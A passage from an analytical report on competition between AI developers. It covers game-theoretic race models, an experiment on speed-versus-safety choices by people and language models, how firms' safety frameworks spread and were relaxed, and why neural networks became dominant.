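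The cancellation is exact only if a firm cannot change the risk by quitting. Suppose one firm's exit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 35%. If catastrophe has a payoff of −200, quitting gives −70 and staying gives −65, so the firm stays. If catastrophe has a payoff of −2,000, quitting gives −700 and staying gives −785, so the firm quits. A worse catastrophe therefore deters a firm only if the firm thinks quitting would lower the risk, which again depends on how replaceable it thinks it is.

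In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, so a tax on computing power could raise it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also encourage private firms to be more careful. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

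### Two firms that can watch and respond

In both models, the competitors decide only once, but real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had endorsed pacing, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* examined when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than racing and doesn't depend on what the firms do. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters occur above the threshold is called the hazard, and might be 4% a year,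 for example. Each firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

In the simplest case, both firms start at the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ as soon as they exceed it. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

- If both pace, they advance at speed g and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year with no danger. Each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit.
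- If both race, profits grow at α − β a year, but the hazard works like an additional discount. Each firm is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times its current profit.

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is the growth that the firms give up by slowing down. If g = 0.6 and α − β = 0.10, they give up 40% of a 10% growth rate, so pacing is better when the hazard exceeds 0.04 a year.

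That figure comes from comparing two things the firms could do jointly. It is the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium, but racing is still one too. A leader that slows down alone gives up profit growth at rate (1 − g)α and gets nothing in return from a rival that keeps racing. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which depends on α itself and not just on α − β. If α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, this cutoff is 0.10 a year.

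| Hazard per year | Is racing together an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Yes | No |
| 4% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% | No | Yes |

When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

If the hazard is 6% and r is 15%, each firm is worth 11.1 times its current profit when both pace and 9.1 times when both race. Both would rather that both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. This counts against the claim that incentives fix the course of technology, because the same technology and incentives can lead both firms to pace or both to race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

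Pacing works in the model because the firms respond to each other. If one is behind, it races to catch up while the leader waits, and then both follow the threshold together. Pacing fails against a rival that never slows down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for such a rival and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start.

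Pacing also has to begin before the firms are too far above the threshold. With the figures above, two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about 22 months to let safety catch up. If safety needed longer, they would keep racing, because the growth they would lose by waiting outweighs the danger. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But patience may be scarce. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it.

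Cooperation between firms does not always make the public safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard and the discount rate are low enough compared with α, firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. They count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If firms also cared about everyone else's losses, racing would be an equilibrium in fewer cases.

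Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice for some time that a firm has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing and deploying a model, during which rivals cannot see the model. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival responds, and keeps that lead afterwards. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag, although racing also remains an equilibrium in this version.

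With the invented figures above, their formula implies that firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 4.5% a year if the lag is no more than about 11 months, and at 6% if it is no more than about four years. Firms near the lower cutoff therefore have the most to gain from letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, track their unreleased models. In this model, more information about rivals makes the race safer, the reverse of what Armstrong and his co-authors found.

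### How much faster than a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of competition's effect. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5% of their compute, and the rest goes to customers. Compute doubles every six months. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about how to control AI when it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed to the danger at that level for longer.

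The main inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan takes four of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example has three developers, and at full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, that chance would fall to about 40%. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys the value of all three developers. Otherwise, each keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize. A developer that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

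Gan's argument depends on how much a developer would want in return for one more month of delay, which differs between developers under a common rule and a developer deciding alone. Under a common rule, all three developers arrive a month later and nobody's odds change. The only cost is the discount on later earnings, 0.25% a month, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

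- It loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize.
- It gets only a third of the reduction in hazard, because its rivals' systems carry the other two thirds.

It therefore delays only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. This threshold is 33 times as high as the one under a common rule. The table shows the effects of this threshold and what would happen if only one of the two forces applied.

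| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

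The common rule nearly ends capability research at first. The takeoff still finishes within six years because the developer's compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, and 0.06% of its final compute is more than all the compute it had at the start. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would leave most of the danger.

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the externality closes 39%, and the average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the two forces reinforce each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed.

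Even the average is weaker evidence about real developers than it seems, because Gan assumes that racing developers put 50% of their compute into research and sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes them do so. The contest therefore has to explain everything that discounting and the externality do not. The result also depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone push developers past 50%, and the contest isn't needed to explain the race. In surveys, AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general ones.

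More competitors make the race faster in this model too. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put in 95%, the maximum, and face an 81% chance. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given research share is the same however many developers there are. If each developer's system carries a fixed hazard instead, developers may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

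#### One developer's restraint

If one developer alone slows to the common-rule share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes directly from the developer that slowed down, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not reacted.

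Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when one firm commits itself, but Gan finds that they may speed up. For small changes, rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a developer keeps without it, where N is the number of developers. With three developers, the prize must be worth more than three times that amount, and with five, more than fifteen times. So a pledge by one firm probably slows its rivals less in a crowded industry than in one with a few firms.

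#### Publishing everything, or auditing safety

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead and there is no race. Each developer's research brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs the danger against the benefit of speed as the whole industry would, and all three slow to the pace of the common rule.

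Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal. A developer that publishes months after training a model has a head start for those months and may keep some research private. Publishing a model's parameters also doesn't reveal everything that went into making it. Gan doesn't consider that published findings reach foreign rivals too. The result is therefore a weak argument for open weights as developers now release them, although it explains how secrecy drives the race.

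The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much by speeding up. The audits might lead developers to spend more on safety, but they would then race harder. If all three developers in the model raised their safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they would put the remaining 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4.1%. Gan does not model how well the audits themselves work, so these figures leave out any accidents they could prevent.

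### Releasing too early or too late

In the models described so far, competition only makes developers faster. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that it can also make them wait too long. In its model, two firms have each finished a system that may be unsafe, and each can release now or spend a period testing first. Once a system is on the market, everyone learns whether it is safe, and its maker can withdraw it if it isn't. Because the two systems are similar, each firm also learns something about its own from the other's release. A firm that releases early, and whose system turns out to be safe, keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

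Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, have built similar voice copiers, and there is a 30% chance that both are unsafe and a 70% chance that both are safe. Safe copiers earn $100,000 a year in total, which the firms split equally if they release at the same time. If only one firm releases in the first year, it keeps 60% of the market in the second. The table shows Alder's expected profit over two years in two situations. In the first, a year of testing reveals for certain whether the copier is safe, and an unsafe release costs $250,000 in damages. In the second, no test exists and the damages are $400,000. Firms that release together share the damages.

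| | Reliable test: Birch waits | Reliable test: Birch releases | No test: Birch waits | No test: Birch releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | $35,000 | $28,000 | $0 | $28,000 |
| Alder releases now | $37,000 | $32,500 | −$8,000 | $10,000 |

When there is a reliable test, Alder and Birch each earn more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both skip the test and earn $32,500 each, although they would have earned $35,000 each if both had waited. This is a race to the bottom, and the public bears any harm that the damages do not cover.

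Without a test, the firms can find out whether the copier is safe only if one of them releases it. Alder would rather let Birch take that risk and enter the market afterwards, which would earn Alder $28,000. Birch reasons the same way, so neither releases, even though each would expect to earn $10,000 if both released now. Economists call this free-riding, because each firm wants the information without taking the risk of releasing first.

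Choi and his co-authors find that firms race to the bottom when the chance of an unsafe system is low and wait too long when it is higher. When it is very high, nobody releases first, which is also what the firms would choose jointly. Premature release is more likely when the first mover has a bigger advantage or the systems are more alike. Sometimes firms release early only because they expect their rivals to, even though it would also be an equilibrium for both to wait.

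Making firms pay for harm solves part of the problem. For a monopolist, the right liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers per dollar of the firm's profit. If consumers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the harm, because it receives only half the benefit. With two firms, the same formula makes their joint interest match society's, but each can still gain at the other's expense by releasing first. Choi and his co-authors therefore see a case for direct rules on risky releases, such as those in the European Union's AI Act.

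### Where the models disagree

The two models give opposite results about transparency mostly because they differ in timing. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down when it sees its rival slowing down, and can punish a rival it sees cheating. Developers that release new models every few months are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that rivals can't see what they keep inside the company.

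The models also differ in how much danger one firm can remove. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so a leader that pauses can make the world safe until its rival overtakes it. In Gan's model, each of the three developers contributes a third of the danger. When several firms are within weeks or months of each other, as they were in 2026, a rival would soon overtake a leader that paused, so Gan's assumption seems more realistic. Fudenberg and Koh's result would fit better if one or two firms were far ahead of the rest.

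How hard firms race depends on how much they gain by being first. Leading models have typically kept the top score for about seven weeks, and a lead that short improves a developer's odds against a rival by only about 13% under Gan's formula. If the contest were half as decisive as Gan assumes, developers would put 8% of their compute into research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. Being first is less of an advantage when customers switch easily. But a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might turn a small lead into a lasting one.

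Delay helps only if developers or others use the time to make AI safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the safety threshold rises by itself, and in Gan's model safety research continues while capability research slows. Gan finds that without this learning even a common rule would not slow development, because a slower takeoff would only prolong the exposure to risk. Aaron Wildavsky argued that people learn about dangers by trial and error, which implies that a pause would also slow the learning. In the model by Choi and his co-authors, releasing a system also reveals whether it is safe. But they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, whereas in the other models the disaster is final. Their case for learning from early releases therefore applies to faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI could undo within days, but not to a loss of control over AI.

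## How people and firms behave when rivals pull ahead

Formal race models assume that every developer calculates correctly. Researchers have tested how people behave in a small race where they must trade speed against safety. Developers' safety policies, tests and releases since 2023 provide evidence of how firms behave.

### A race between pairs of strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people recruited online play rival technology companies in a race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 units that round and a safe choice earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds,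 and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

The winner of a race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose unsafely in half the rounds in the group with a 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

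Even at the 90% maximum, a single unsafe choice could greatly increase a player's expected earnings. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safely earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units, with a 10% chance of losing them. The player therefore earns 99.4 units on average.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose unsafely less often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafely 56% of the time.

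The researchers added the 10% group after their first results differed from their model's predictions. The unsafe share in that group was 64%, so people may respond to the level of risk when it is very low. The evidence for this is weak, however. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, and the difference in the unsafe share was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

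Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants' odds of choosing unsafely were about 2.3 times as high if their rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But in the kind of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect was less than half the size of the smallest one in their main regressions and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

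The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper is named after this finding. When both players had just chosen safely, trailing by one more step raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rose to 0.113 when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the regression. In a simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all players, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafely.

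The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks other than fear of falling behind. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who chose unsafely and lost still kept the higher payments from each round. A real developer that causes an accident while in second place has no such protection.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people take more risks than they would alone. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, and a board that deliberates for weeks over billions of dollars may not behave like one person with £2 at stake. The experiment does suggest that people respond to their rivals' choices even when the rules stay the same. Participants made unsafe choices more often after a rival's unsafe move and less often after a safe one, so safe behavior could spread between rivals as unsafe behavior does.

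### The same game played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The human data come from the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who are also co-authors of this paper, so it is not an independent check on their findings about people.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafely 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Players with similar averages can play very differently. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose unsafely in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. People's choices varied much more than any single model's.

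The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while the distance between the players best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. Instructions had a larger effect than either. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

A model can return a legal move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models they compared. They also ran races with three, four and five players, and GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of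 rivals, as several theoretical race models predict, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

The seven models faced identical payoffs and risks, so their results show that this game's incentives allow very different behaviour. The results are not evidence about companies.

### The argument for a race to the top

Anthropic has made the best-known case that rivalry between developers can raise safety standards. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values and describes a market in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems".

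Anthropic's main attempt to start such a race was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped other developers would introduce similar policies, which would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation.

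When a leading developer adopts a safety practice and remains competitive, its rivals can see that they could adopt it too without falling behind. Customers, employees and journalists can then ask the rivals why they don't, and officials have a working example on which to base a rule. This could succeed where alignment fails as a selling point, because buyers don't have to judge safety for themselves. But outsiders must be able to see what the leader is doing, and the practice must not burden the leader so much that it loses its position.

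If the argument is right, we should expect rivals to copy the leader's conduct as well as its documents, and to keep to that conduct when it becomes expensive.

### How safety frameworks spread

Other developers did publish frameworks, some of them much later than Anthropic.

| Developer | First safety framework | Months after Anthropic's | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – | Britain was preparing the Bletchley Park summit, held six weeks later |
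| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3.0 | Britain had asked firms for their safety policies before the summit |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 7.9 | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16.5 | The Seoul deadline was a week away |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 16.7 | The Seoul deadline had arrived |

The Seoul deadline came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024. Each promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level, but nobody could enforce these promises. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, after missing its own deadline in May. Z.ai had signed under its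 earlier name, Zhipu, but did not publish a framework in time. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed.

Anthropic counts the spread of frameworks as a success for its policy, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI is the better example because it followed quickly, before any agreement obliged it to. But the British government had also asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit, and six of them, including OpenAI, had done so by the end of October 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, was publicly urging developers to adopt such policies too.

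The dates of the later frameworks match the summits too closely for rivalry alone to explain them. Meta competed with Anthropic throughout 2024 but published its framework in the week before the deadline. Anthropic's example may still have mattered by giving governments something specific to ask for. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require, or will require, large developers to publish frameworks. Where the law requires a framework, publishing one is no longer evidence of a race to the top.

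### Shorter tests and weaker pledges

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had six months to check GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the tests. People familiar with the newer tests said the testing had become less thorough as the company tried to keep its competitive edge. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 before its release that month, also wrote that it had relatively little time to do so.

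OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The comparison is still informative because GPT-4 had no close rival when OpenAI was testing it, while o3 had several. Testing time fell as rivals came closer, as we would expect if competition were pushing OpenAI to move faster. But automation could explain some of the fall, and a short automated test may catch more problems than a long manual one.

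Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, and so limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer, a condition it included to avoid a race to the bottom.

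That condition limits how far OpenAI's standards can fall, but it ties them to those of a less careful rival. Suppose Alder's voice copier has a filter that blocks 95% of attempted frauds, and Birch starts selling a copier whose filter blocks 40%. If Alder judged that the fraudsters would use Birch's copier anyway, a similar clause would let it weaken its own filter to 45%, which would still be stricter than Birch's.

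Anthropic's earlier policies had also allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, so the two firms had similar escape clauses as well as similar safeguards.

Anthropic loosened its own requirements several times, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of well. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It reasoned that the dangers in question didn't depend on that kind of theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus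 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

None of these explanations mentions competitors, but Anthropic did mention them when it made a larger change in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. The new version replaced that commitment with plans Anthropic would carry out alone and industry-wide recommendations it would not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors.

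| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
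| A competitor close behind has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first situation may rarely arise, because leads at the frontier have been short. The second requires every competitor at that level to be careful, so one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the commitment. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations. Firms can also pause without promising to beforehand, as OpenAI did when it suspended some training in August 2026.

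Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Firms in the formal models stay in the race for the same reason, and any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest could make this argument. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. It gave up the pledge because of pressure it expected, before the pledge had caused it to fall behind the frontier.

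Anthropic gives other reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The American government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Some safeguards may also be more than any single company can provide. The research organisation RAND judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

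The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) attributed the dropped pledge to pressure to make money and beat competitors. That is only part of Anthropic's explanation, and the company could have had trouble meeting its highest security standards even without competitors. But that difficulty does not explain why its remaining commitments to delay depend on what competitors do.

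Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, blames the developers for the pressure they now cite. He told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*) that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His claim is hard to test, but there is a related weakness in the race to the top. A firm can drop a voluntary standard whenever it chooses, so its rivals cannot count on the standard lasting.

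### Copying a document and copying a practice

Two organisations have graded developers in ways that help separate what they write from what they do. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded only the written frameworks. In December 2025 it scored those of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best elements of all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. No company came close to that, although its rivals' better ideas were public and copying the text would have taken little effort. Most frameworks also did not specify the point at which the company would pause development.

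The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct. The institute's staff collect public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and independent experts then grade the companies. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very advanced systems. The table shows the overall grades in three editions.

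| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

All five developers improved over the year, and OpenAI caught up with Anthropic, as one would expect in a race to the top. But the institute changed its indicators between editions, which may account for some of the improvement. All three editions came out before Anthropic removed its pause pledge. In December 2025, no developer scored above a D for its plans to control very advanced AI. The institute has a stake in the debate because it favours stricter rules, and it funded Han's work on the race experiment.

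Firms do not always follow their own published frameworks. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic disclosed them itself, and outsiders could hardly have discovered them otherwise. A rival can quickly copy a published framework but usually cannot see how carefully the leader follows it.

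Pressure from rivals may have led xAI to publish a safety report for Grok 4. The company released the model without one in July 2025, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. The report came out about six weeks later. By then xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so the criticism was probably not the only cause.

The best evidence that AI developers copy each other's safeguards concerns biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on filters that block dangerous requests and answers about such weapons. OpenAI introduced comparable safeguards with its ChatGPT agent in July. Anthropic says that other companies' filters resembled its own. OpenAI might have built its filters anyway, since its own framework already called for stronger safeguards at a certain level of capability and its models were approaching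 that level. Either way, the safeguard spread among direct competitors, and Anthropic found its cost reasonable.

Developers clearly copied the idea of a safety framework, mostly when governments had set a date. Some evidence suggests they also copied an affordable safeguard, but in these cases no firm copied a promise to stop and kept it once it expected that to be expensive. Anthropic's current policy makes a similar distinction. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not commit to delaying a model while it does so.

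## Competition between ways of building AI

AI developers copy each other's methods as well as each other's safeguards. Every frontier developer now builds its models from large neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. If this approach won because it was the best available, competition between approaches led developers to better systems, but if it won through luck or an early lead, a better approach may have lost.

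### Why neural networks won

From the 1950s, many AI researchers wrote logical rules into computers by hand. In the 1980s they built expert systems, which stored the knowledge and rules of thumb of specialists. Neural networks learn from examples instead. The main ideas behind them are almost as old as the hand-written systems, but for decades only a minority of researchers pursued them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could compute some things only if every unit was connected to every input, and sceptics thought networks with several layers would need too much computation. In the 1980s researchers found an efficient way to train such networks, called backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

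Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became the dominant way of building AI in the 2010s. AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs, started the boom in 2012. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton gave the best-known explanation for this kind of victory in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that take advantage of computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves overtook programs built around human understanding of the game.

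Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives more weight to luck, arguing that an idea succeeds partly because suitable chips, software and data happen to exist. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) apply her argument to deep learning, which took off once researchers could run it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games. Its success then attracted money for more data and computing infrastructure, which made it more successful still.

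Sutton's and Hooker's explanations of deep learning's success can both be true. Deep learning improved with more computation, and GPUs supplied it. But GPUs are fast only at certain work, mainly doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, so cheaper GPUs help some methods much more than others. Sutton's argument explains why a method that used computation well would win, and Hooker's explains why that method was deep learning.

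Spiking networks may have lost the hardware lottery. Their units respond only when an input changes, as nerve cells do, which saves much energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, report that researchers proposed them as an alternative in the 1990s but that they never caught on, largely because they run poorly on standard chips. Hardware doesn't explain every neglected idea. Researchers could often imitate another feature of nerve cells, the way their branches transform signals before combining them, by changing a single line of code, but few have. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute this to the field's pursuit of whatever works and its limited interest in resembling the brain.

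The benchmarks that researchers use to compare methods may also have favoured deep learning. Several rival machine-learning methods, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks were partly responsible. Deep learning models reliably score higher as they get larger, so a researcher who needs a record score to publish is safest making small improvements to them. A method that needed less data or was easier to understand would have gained little from these strengths, because the benchmarks didn't measure them.

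### How an early lead becomes permanent

Lock-in occurs when an option stays dominant because people have built so much around it, whether or not it is the best. The economist Brian Arthur modelled how this happens in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and developed the argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His model assumes increasing returns, meaning each option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

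Suppose people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses option A or B. Half of them value A 10 units more than B, and the other half value B 10 units more than A. Each person adds 1 unit to the value of the option they choose.

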